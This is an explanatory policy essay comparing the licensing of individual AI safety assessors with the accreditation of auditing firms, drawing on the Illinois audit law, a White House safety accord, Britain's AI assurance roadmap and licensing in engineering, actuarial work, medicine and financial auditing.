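# Licensing individual AI assessors or accrediting auditing firms

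## Who may assess an AI developer's safety today

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. For most of their history, these companies have judged for themselves whether their models were safe. Governments and customers now want outsiders to check, and the companies have begun to agree. Few rules determine who may act as an assessor, meaning a person or organization outside a developer that examines its systems or safety practices and reports on them.

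Other fields decided long ago whether to license individuals or accredit organizations, and they chose differently. States license surgeons and structural engineers individually. For testing laboratories, an accreditation body usually inspects the laboratory and vouches for it as an organization, regardless of who does the testing. Which approach suits AI depends a good deal on what the assessors do.

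### Testing a model and auditing a company

Some assessors run evaluations, which test what a model can or will do. An evaluator might ask a model questions about growing a dangerous virus and have biologists grade the answers, or give it a simulated computer network and see whether it breaks in. Other assessors audit companies, checking whether a developer did what a law, a standard or its own safety plan requires, and then issue a signed report. An auditor reads the plan, asks for records of the tests the developer promised, and interviews the people who could have stopped a release.

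A good result from assessing either a model or its developer does not guarantee a good result from assessing the other. A model may pass every evaluation while its developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, on a poorly secured server. A company may also follow its safety plan exactly and still release a dangerous model because the plan was poor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that even rigorous tests of models are not enough by themselves. They say that risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, and that a model can do harm even if it is used only inside the company that built it. The auditor they propose would therefore both verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The risks they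 consider are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed in 2023, distinguishes between ways of checking a developer's safety claims. In a confirmatory assessment, an outside assessor reviews the developer's tests, may repeat some of them, and judges whether the conclusions hold. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods. The first requires the ability to find flaws in an argument and the second the ability to build new tests, so they may need different people.

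Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research specialize in evaluations. The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new CAISI testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. It adds that all these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator.

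Assurance firms have long examined their clients' financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy controls, and some now sell the same service for AI. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has joined with AIUC to offer a standard review of a firm's security controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls this offering a promising step. Desai says that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. That seems right, and it makes it hard to write a single test of an assessor's fitness.

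Assessors of every kind depend on what the developer chooses to show them. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who give assessors more access do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels, and today's best practice reaches only the lowest.

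### License, certification, registration, accreditation

A license is legal permission for a person to do work that is forbidden without it, and the authority that grants it can take it away. Physicians, for example, need one to treat patients. Lawyers use the term "reserved act" for a task that only license holders may perform, such as an engineer sealing a structural design.

Certification is weaker than licensing. A certifying body states that a person, process or product meets set criteria, but this does not by itself bar anyone else from the work. In most places, for example, personal trainers can take clients without being certified.

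Registration is entry on a list of practitioners, with or without proof of competence. In several US states, home-improvement contractors must register with a state office but do not have to pass an examination. Homeowners can use the list to find a contractor whose work proves faulty, but being on it is little evidence of skill.

Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that an organization is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect, certify or audit. When a laboratory that tests drinking water seeks accreditation, for example, the accreditation body examines its methods, equipment, staffing and independence. The accreditation belongs to the laboratory, not to the chemists who work there.

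Writers on AI policy often fail to distinguish these terms. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, recommend an "Accreditation Program with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements" for frontier AI auditors. Accreditation suggests that organizations would hold the status, whereas specialty endorsements sound more like something an individual would hold, as on a pilot's license. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with power to revoke accreditation. If losing accreditation would put an auditor out of business, accreditation would work much as a license does. The word "auditor" adds to the confusion because it can mean a person or a firm. The British government, for one, has had to choose among quality schemes of these kinds for AI assurance, so the distinctions matter in practice.

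### The audit that Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its enrolled text (the final version that both chambers passed), requires an audit of any "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

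Such a developer must hire a third party to do an independent audit every year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. If a company already trains frontier models and first passes the revenue threshold in 2028, it would qualify at the start of 2029, and its audit duty would start around the beginning of April.

The auditor assesses whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, to release a report with each new model, and to make no materially misleading statements about those risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The section does not require the auditor to run new tests on a model, so this is an audit rather than an evaluation, as those terms are used above. The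 developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The Act requires the third party to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". That competence includes experience in employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The experience requirement tests an organization more than a person, because a firm can meet it by having hired such people before, and the Act does not require them to work on the current audit. The Act also does not name a body to which the auditor must demonstrate its competence. In practice, the developer judges it first, when it picks the auditor.

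The provisions on money are firmer. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

Individuals first appear in the audit report, which must list the personnel who took part, disclose any conflicts of interest they had and the third party's procedures for managing such conflicts, and carry "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results". Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The public will be able to see who signed unless one of those grounds covers the names.

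The law requires a lead auditor to sign and certify the results, but it does not require the lead auditor to be licensed, certified or registered, or the firm to be accredited. No official approves the choice of auditor beforehand.

The penalties match this pattern. A large frontier developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work or signs a false report, though it leaves duties under other laws in place. A developer that knowingly hired an incompetent auditor might well count as having failed to obtain the audit the Act describes, but the developer, not the auditor, would pay the penalty.

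Illinois also lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. Among other conditions, the federal law or document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the state requires. No frontier AI bill in Congress has become law, and the White House has so far obtained only promises.

### The White House accord

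On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. These companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are working, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

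"Auditor or evaluator" covers two different services, and a company could apparently keep its promise by using either. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

Desai objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Another practitioner made a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both have a commercial interest, and rules on qualifications would probably favor established firms like theirs,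 but the gap they describe is real. The Illinois Act at least bars financial interests and requires a signature.

The companies set deadlines for their promises on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised that by December 31, 2026 it would set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, and would announce how it planned to implement its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

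If a company hires an auditor on the last day of December, the auditor will start a month before the company must have the standards that an auditor would normally check it against. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Reuters report named no auditor that any of the six companies had hired and gave no terms of engagement, so the companies still had to negotiate fees, access and the right to publish unfavorable findings.

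If the companies keep their promises, each will soon be paying someone to assess its safety, and from 2028 Illinois will require a named individual to sign such an assessment. Readers of the report will want a reason to trust it beyond the developer's choice of auditor. Policymakers could license the person who signs, accredit the firm that employs that person, do both, or do neither while the methods are still so new.

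## The case for licensing the individual assessor

Illinois requires a lead auditor's signature but sets no personal qualifications for the signatory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026. Three weeks later, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complained in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". No board admits or disciplines AI auditors, and no register lists them. Both writers co-founded AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company, so they stand to gain if such a profession forms.

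They conclude in their column that no candidates are ready. Like Desai, they think that accounting firms and evaluation groups each have only part of the necessary skill, and that many evaluation groups also have research ties to the developers. They say the Act forbids such ties, which seems too strong, since the Act bars financial interests, which a research partnership need not involve.

Malackowski and Malackowski draw encouragement from three historical precedents. An insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade graded grain so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. According to the Malackowskis, the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave rise to an auditing profession in which a named partner signs. Only the accounting precedent supports a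 personal license, because buyers of lamps and wheat relied on an institution's name. New York had created the title of certified public accountant in 1896, and other states had followed. Congress could therefore call on people whom the states had already examined, but Illinois has no such pool of AI assessors.

### How engineers, actuaries and physicians qualify

State boards license American engineers. Their national council, NCEES, publishes a template statute, the *Model Law* (2018), and each state decides how much of it to adopt. The *Model Law* makes it unlawful to practice engineering, or offer to, without a license or an exemption. A candidate normally earns an accredited engineering degree and passes an examination in engineering fundamentals around the time of graduation. The candidate then needs four years of "progressive" experience, usually under a licensed engineer, and the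 board must find the work good enough to suggest that the candidate is competent. A relevant master's degree can reduce the four years to three, and a doctorate can reduce them to two.

The candidate must also pass a second examination, in the practice of a particular discipline. Most states now let candidates take it before they have finished their required years of experience. According to SRU's *Engineer Licensing Requirements by State*, a university guide, this examination tests for minimum competency. The candidate must also provide five references and be of good character.

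A licensed engineer may then take "responsible charge" of a project, which the Model Law defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. The engineer in charge of a bridge need not calculate every beam but must direct the people who do. The engineer stamps the finished design with a seal showing their name, license number and state. Building departments generally reject plans that lack a required seal, which makes sealing a reserved act. An engineer can lose the license for sealing work they neither did nor supervised.

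An engineer's license expires unless the engineer keeps up with continuing education. An engineer who moves to another state can apply there by "comity", which means the new state accepts the old state's examinations and tests the engineer only on its own rules. Under the Model Law, engineering firms also need a certificate, and must name a licensed engineer as managing agent to get one.

Most states exempt a good deal of engineering from licensing rules. Some state laws let manufacturers and utilities use their own unlicensed employees for engineering work, according to EJCDC (2014), a committee that writes standard engineering contracts. NSPE's *Professional licensing exemptions* counts 53 US states and territories with exemptions. An engineer who designs brakes for a carmaker therefore often needs no license, while one who designs a footbridge for a small town does. NCEES amended its Model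 Law to put a licensed engineer in charge of products, machines and systems that can affect public safety, but EJCDC pointed out that the change has no effect until states adopt it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants to abolish the exemptions that let a company's own employees do engineering work without a license. It got some support after gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts killed one person in September 2018. NSPE (2019) reported that federal accident investigators had drawn attention to license exemptions during their inquiry, and Massachusetts soon required an engineer's seal on gas utilities' plans. If AI followed the usual pattern in engineering, a developer's own staff could build and test a model without a license, but an outside assessor would need one.

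Actuaries estimate, among other things, how much money an insurer must hold to pay future claims. US states do not license them as they license engineers. Their credentials come from professional bodies, chiefly the Society of Actuaries, which covers life, health and pensions, and the Casualty Actuarial Society, which covers car, home and liability insurance. Candidates take a long series of examinations, usually over several years and while working. (Pensions are an exception, since a federal board enrolls the actuaries who certify pension plans.)

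An actuary needs more than a credential to sign a formal opinion. The American Academy of Actuaries' qualification standards call for at least three years of responsible actuarial experience and 30 hours of continuing education a year. An actuary who signs the yearly opinion that insurers file with regulators must also have experience with the kind of insurance it covers.

State insurance rules build on these private credentials. An insurer's board must appoint a qualified actuary, who signs an opinion for the state regulator on whether the company's reserves are adequate. If a property insurer replaces its appointed actuary, it must notify the regulator within days. It must also report any disagreements from the previous two years about the opinion and ask the former actuary to confirm or dispute its account. The appointed actuary may be the insurer's own employee, so the rules do more to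 ensure qualifications than independence. Still, they show that a state can require a qualified person's signature without setting up a licensing board. Illinois could do the same for lead auditors if a respectable credential existed.

Physicians need a license and, in practice, specialty certification. A state medical board grants the license to a candidate who has a medical degree, has passed a three-part national examination and, in most states, has finished at least a year of supervised hospital training. The license covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist may legally perform heart surgery, although no hospital would allow it. Hospitals rely on specialty certification, which private boards award after a full residency of three to seven years and a further examination. The law does not require it, but many hospitals and insurers do.

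Engineers can also earn voluntary specialty certificates, and NSPE opposes any law that would require them in addition to the license or in place of it. AI assessors could copy this arrangement, with a general license for everyone who signs assessments and voluntary certificates in fields such as biological risk or cybersecurity.

### From the signature to the license

The argument for licensing AI assessors begins with the judgment they exercise. Suppose a team tests a model and finds that it cannot help anyone grow a dangerous virus. Someone has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the testers asked the wrong questions, and whether the remaining doubt is small enough to sign the report. In a speech reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026), Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, compared AI assurance with medicine,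 law, architecture and engineering. Logan said society built qualifications and oversight around those professions after learning "sometimes painfully" what happens without them. On this view, a professional has to use judgment and not simply follow instructions.

A frontier assessment is the work of a team, and no one member understands all of it. Research by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A lead auditor who signs for both kinds of work vouches for some things they cannot check.

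Engineers deal with this by sealing only the work in their own discipline. On a large building, the structural engineer seals the structural drawings and the electrical engineer seals the electrical ones. AI assessors could divide their signatures too, though they lack engineering's settled boundaries between disciplines. The objection makes a license harder to design, but somebody would still have to answer for the overall conclusion and be competent to judge it.

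Supporters also say that a license protects the career of an assessor who refuses to soften a finding, because the license belongs to the assessor rather than the firm. If only the firm is accredited, it can dismiss the assessor and keep its accreditation, while the assessor leaves with no comparable credential. A licensed assessor could take the license to the next job and, under a comity rule, to another state.

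A license protects an assessor only if other clients will hire them. Thousands of firms and public agencies employ structural engineers, but there are few frontier developers. An assessor with a reputation for delivering bad news could keep a valid license and never sign another frontier audit. In so small a market, the actuaries' rule on replacements might do more good, and it would work with or without licensing. If a developer had to tell the regulator why it had changed auditors, and the old auditor could reply, the developer would have a reason to hesitate before dropping a critical one.

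A license can also be taken away. Under the Model Law, a board may reprimand or fine an engineer, or suspend or revoke the engineer's license, for negligence, incompetence, misconduct or knowingly signing a false statement. Punishment in one state is grounds for punishment in another, so an engineer cannot easily escape by moving. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Licensing would fill that gap if the disciplinary body used its powers.

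The threat of losing a license would weigh less on an AI assessor than on a surgeon. A surgeon without a license cannot operate anywhere in the state, but an assessor without one could go to work for a developer and run much the same tests in-house, quite possibly for more money. Software specialists have also shown little interest in a license that their employers do not ask for. The state boards' council introduced a licensing examination in software engineering in 2013, which fewer than a hundred people took in its first five sittings, and dropped it in 2019.

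Disciplinary bodies would have trouble spotting bad work. When a bridge collapses, investigators check the engineer's calculations, but a poor assessment of a model may never come to light if nobody misuses the model. The threat of discipline would probably deter people who have built a career on signing audits more than the technical experts whom the field most needs.

A license also imposes a duty on the person who holds it. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) argues that the public is best served when someone in the chain of decisions has technical expertise and also "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". An engineer whose employer wants a seal on an unsafe design must refuse. If an AI auditor found that a developer had skipped a promised test, and the auditor's own firm wanted the finding left out to keep the client, a licensed auditor could answer that omitting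 it would be professional misconduct. The manager would recognize that as a stronger argument than personal conscience.

The manager could still give the report to a more obliging colleague, who would not need a license unless the law reserved the signature for license holders. Confidentiality is another difficulty. The evidence in a frontier audit may include trade secrets or details of how to misuse a model, so an auditor who took it to the press might break a contract or do real harm. In an earlier paper on professional registration, BCS also asked for strong, supported routes for whistleblowing, which suggests it did not expect registration to be enough. The duty would have most force if the law both reserved the signature and specified which official the auditor should approach when the firm would not listen.

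Finally, licensing individuals could make it easier for new firms to compete. Three experienced evaluators who left a large firm to start their own could show clients their licenses on the first day. Under accreditation, they would have to build an organization and then wait for someone to inspect it. The British government raises a related concern, that certifying an assessor's methods would shut out small firms. It cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The survey is only loosely relevant to accrediting firms because it concerns certifying products.

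Licenses also shut people out. A rule modeled on engineering, with a set degree and four years of supervised practice, would exclude many of today's best evaluators, because their field is barely older than four years and has almost no licensed seniors to supervise them. Assurance firms in Britain already say they cannot find enough people with the right mix of skills. A license also would not provide the secure premises, computing power and insurance that a developer is likely to demand before giving an outsider access to its systems. Small firms might gain most by doing specialist work on audits led by larger firms. Even then, the license would have to be open to people who learned the work outside an approved course.

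### Britain starts with individuals

The British government has compared the options more openly than most in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on September 3, 2025. "Assurance" here covers any work that measures and communicates whether an AI system can be trusted, from checking a hiring tool for bias to auditing a company's governance. The department counted 524 companies in this market, with about 12,500 employees, and frontier assessment is a small part of it.

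The department considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes assessors use, and accrediting firms. It concluded that professionalisation, its term for the individual route, had the greatest near-term potential to improve quality and help the market grow. Firms could use their employees' credentials to win customers' confidence, and newcomers would know which training was worth paying for. The department also saw rising demand, citing BCS's call for a register and the certificates that an alliance of professional bodies already offers data scientists.

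The department gave more reasons against the alternatives. Many technical standards for AI are new and little used, so certifying an assessor's process could imply "consensus where it does not exist". Assessors often combine several methods to suit the client, and a certificate for a fixed process would make it harder to change those methods as knowledge improves. The department thought general requirements for accrediting firms would be hard to write because the firms' services differ so much. The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but the department judged existing efforts limited in scope.

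These are fair points, but some of them also count against certifying individuals. To test an assessor's competence, an examiner needs to know what a competent assessor does. According to the roadmap, nobody has settled which skills the work requires, assurance firms mostly train auditors in-house, and aspiring auditors have no clear route into the job. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance were issued by a UKAS-accredited organization. Agreement can take a long time even in an old profession. American engineers are still arguing over which degrees should count, and NCEES (2025) recorded that delegates to its 2024 meeting had asked to reword the Model Law to admit graduates of engineering technology programs.

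The department accepted much of this. It warned that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature", and proposed starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work it considers relatively mature. It looked to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a common standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and recognizes specialisms within it. This is not licensing, because the department does not propose in its roadmap to forbid anyone from assessing AI systems. A person removed from a future register could still work for any client willing to hire them. Supporters of licensing can fairly claim that the British government wants to start with individuals, but not that it supports restricting assessment to license holders.

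BCS recommends that AI practitioners be required to register, ideally with chartered status, a British title that a professional body awards after assessing a member's competence. It argues that registration binds people to a code of conduct, obliges them to keep their skills current and lets employers check both. BCS pushes hardest for this in the public sector, where its *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) calls for registration to be an essential condition of all technology roles, including those of contractors.

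The public seems to like the idea. BCS commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 2,202 British adults online on August 6 and 7, 2025, and *Trustworthy Technology* reports the results:

| Question | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code | 85% agreed |
| Professionals in high-impact AI roles should have to be chartered or registered | 82% agreed |
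| Registration and a code would make them trust an IT professional more | 75%, including 21% "a lot more" |
| They trust IT professionals at least a fair amount to act in the public's interest on major systems | 52% |
| An independent professional body such as BCS should be responsible for standards | 50% |
| The UK government should be responsible for standards | 46% |

The survey asked about the people who build and run systems, not assessors. Going by BCS's summary, the statement about a register mentioned doctors and lawyers, which invites agreement, and respondents did not have to weigh the benefits against higher prices or a shortage of staff. BCS also keeps its own register. The figures show that the public is comfortable with professional registration in technology, but not whether registered assessors would do better work.

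In June 2026 the government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the roadmap had promised. BCS leads it, with the technologist Emma McGuigan as chair. According to BCS's launch announcement, the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group, which is meant to represent companies that build, buy and deploy AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

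The consortium has divided its work into five streams, according to BCS. One is to define the skills that assurance work requires, drawing on neighboring fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit. Another is to write the voluntary code, with standards of behavior, independence and accountability, and to work out how practitioners would show that they follow it. BCS calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for this. A third group is mapping what information assessors need from their clients, and a fourth is comparing British standards with those of the EU and the US. The fifth is to consider the longer-term questions of whether certification or registration is the better path to a recognized profession, and how to treat assessors who work inside the companies they assess.

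BCS argued for registration before the consortium existed, so it is not a neutral convener. In *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, BCS says its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* adds that the consortium will advocate for the new profession as well as produce documents for it. UKAS and the British Standards Institution bring the viewpoint of accreditation and standards, so BCS will at least have to argue its case to people whose work inclines them toward other answers.

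The code and the skills framework were still in preparation in the autumn of 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting on September 28. The notice also said that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The organizers planned to test the emerging framework against practitioners' experience and to discuss a path to certification that would start with AI auditing. The consortium's initial one-year term runs until about June 2027, roughly six months before the first Illinois audit duties begin.

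## The case for accrediting the firm

Accreditation bodies have started to approve firms, though so far for only one kind of AI audit, while the British consortium is still drafting a code for individual assessors. Supporters of accrediting firms point out that assessing a frontier model takes a team, a secure place to work and a great deal of computing power. An organization supplies these, so they think the organization should have to qualify rather than the individual assessor.

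### The accreditation chain

A company that wants to show customers that it manages AI responsibly can hire a certification body, which audits the company and issues a certificate. Customers usually cannot tell whether the certification body is competent, so a national accreditation body checks this. The British government has appointed UKAS to do this. The United States has several accreditation bodies, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board is probably the best known.

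Accreditation bodies work from international standards, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. When a certification body applies to UKAS, assessors read its procedures, check how it trains its auditors and review files from past audits. They also accompany its auditors to a client and watch them work, which is known as a witnessed assessment. Even at a firm with an excellent manual, an auditor may let a client's manager dismiss an awkward question, which only an observer would notice.

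The applicant must correct any failings before UKAS accredits it. UKAS then normally returns every year and carries out a full reassessment every fourth year. If the firm's work deteriorates, UKAS can suspend the accreditation, withdraw it or narrow its scope. A suspended firm may not issue accredited certificates, but it can usually keep selling unaccredited ones, because accreditation is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it.

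### What an AI management certificate covers

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which a company governs the AI it builds or uses. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under that standard, covering auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and how they conduct audits. These audits call for technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills as well as knowledge of the client's industry. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says this combination is not naturally present in one person (*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, 2025).

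In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for this work, with 12 more in a second group. The seven included Schellman and an arm of BSI, Britain's national standards body. UKAS had hired technical specialists and was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

An auditor assessing a developer against ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether it has a process for finding and treating risks, and samples records to see whether staff follow it. The auditor does not have to test a model, and the developer decides which of its activities the certificate covers. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate and still release a model that helps a novice grow a virus, if it followed an orderly process for judging that risk but reached the wrong answer.

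Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is reasonable evidence that Anthropic runs a documented management system, but not of what its models can do. Such a certificate also would not satisfy the Illinois Act, under which the auditor must check a developer against its own published safety plan. A certification body might cite its accreditation to help show "demonstrated competence", but the accreditation would be for a different audit. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, warns that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard covering every kind of AI audit.

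BSI (2025) promoted the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and pointed out that AI developers themselves supply many of the assurance services sold in Britain. BSI also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, so it would gain if customers insisted on accredited auditors.

So do the American firms that want rules for their own industry. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before an assessment begins, and independent review of an assessor's quality. Desai also sees accreditation as a way to verify competence and impartiality "where appropriate". The column states that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan, vice president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN, made a similar case on Federal News Network. A-LIGN's site, which carries his staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*, offers ISO 42001 audits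 among many other services. Such rules would favor both firms but would also subject them to closer inspection, which is some evidence that they are sincere.

### Inspecting the audits themselves

American financial auditing goes further. Enron and WorldCom collapsed after publishing false accounts that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Until then, audit firms had largely reviewed one another. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and made it illegal for a firm to audit a company listed in the United States without registering with the board.

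To register, a firm gives the board a list of its public-company clients and the fees they pay, a description of its quality controls, the names of the accountants who work on the audits, and details of any legal or disciplinary proceedings against it. It must also agree to cooperate when the board asks for documents or testimony. Registration is mostly disclosure, and the board learns much more about a firm's competence from inspections.

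The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose which audits to examine without input from the firm. They pick some at random and others because the client's accounts look hard to audit, then read the working papers and question the audit team. They also review the firm's quality controls. The board publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

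A witnessed assessment shows how auditors behave when they know someone is watching, while a PCAOB inspector reviews finished work that the auditors could not be sure anyone would reopen. An inspector of AI audits might take a signed report on a frontier model and ask why the evaluators stopped testing when they did. The PCAOB still finds serious deficiencies in many of the audits it selects, so inspection does not guarantee good work, but without it few outsiders would know about those deficiencies.

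The board can fine a firm, require changes to its practices or revoke its registration. It can also bar individuals from working for any registered firm. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff shared answers to training tests, and permanently barred a former head of its audit practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board and can overturn its sanctions. A firm that loses its registration must stop auditing listed companies, so registration works as a license for the firm.

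The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million, which it raised mainly from thousands of public companies. A board for frontier AI would have far fewer audits to inspect, but it would need specialists whom the developers pay extremely well, and it would have only a few companies to bill.

Brundage and colleagues had the PCAOB in mind when they proposed an "auditor of auditors", a comparison others had made before them. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for mandatory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. They imagine an insurer that uses AI to set premiums and overcharges some neighborhoods. An auditor with access to its systems traces the fault to old accident data, from when more young drivers lived there, and later audits check that the insurer has fixed it. The example supports their argument because the auditor can compare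 the prices with the claims, but an auditor looking for a frontier model's most dangerous abilities would often have no evidence that reliable to check the results against.

Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies AI audits, presented a plan for an oversight board at a Stanford conference in November 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the board would certify auditors, set standards for audits and oversee them. A national incident reporting system would help decide which AI products to audit first, and regulators would ensure that certified auditors could access the data they needed. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three co-authors compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, found that their designs differed widely, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable unless policymakers paid careful attention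 to the institutions around them.

Certification under Raji's plan would test outside assessors and give them a right of access. Farley and Lansang report that legal risk has discouraged independent auditors, who could face claims under a US computer crime law for collecting data from a website against its terms of service. Developers can also refuse access to outsiders, but refusal would be harder to justify if a public board had already checked the assessor's competence and security. Raji's proposal would allow certification of either people or organizations, but checking how an assessor stores a developer's data would largely mean evaluating an organization.

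### Private verifiers with a government license

Under the PCAOB's system, private firms check companies against rules others write. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, would let private firms write many of the rules too. They made this proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

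In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government sets the results it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each regulated company hires one of them. In banking, for example, the government might set a threshold for consumers' access to credit. A private regulator would work out what lenders' AI systems had to do to meet it, turn this into technical requirements and check that its clients complied. The government would monitor the results and discipline a regulator that missed the target. Hadfield and Clark intend the private regulators to compete by finding cheaper and cleverer methods, but not by offering the public less protection.

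Private regulation is attractive for AI because a private regulator can change technical requirements much faster than a legislature can. But the government has to be able to measure the results. Officials can count loans or car crashes, while if the goal is that no model ever helps to cause a pandemic, careless and careful regulators will both report zero such pandemics until the first one happens. Meanwhile, developers would have good reason to choose whichever regulator required the least of them.

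American legislators have taken up a narrower version, in which the government approves "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, to assess AI developers. California's SB 813 is the furthest along. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), prepared for a July 1 hearing, analyzed a version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of safety standards, one for basic legal compliance and one for developers who wanted to show that they went further. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for hospitals, banks and every other user of AI. In August, legislators removed the commission and its standards.

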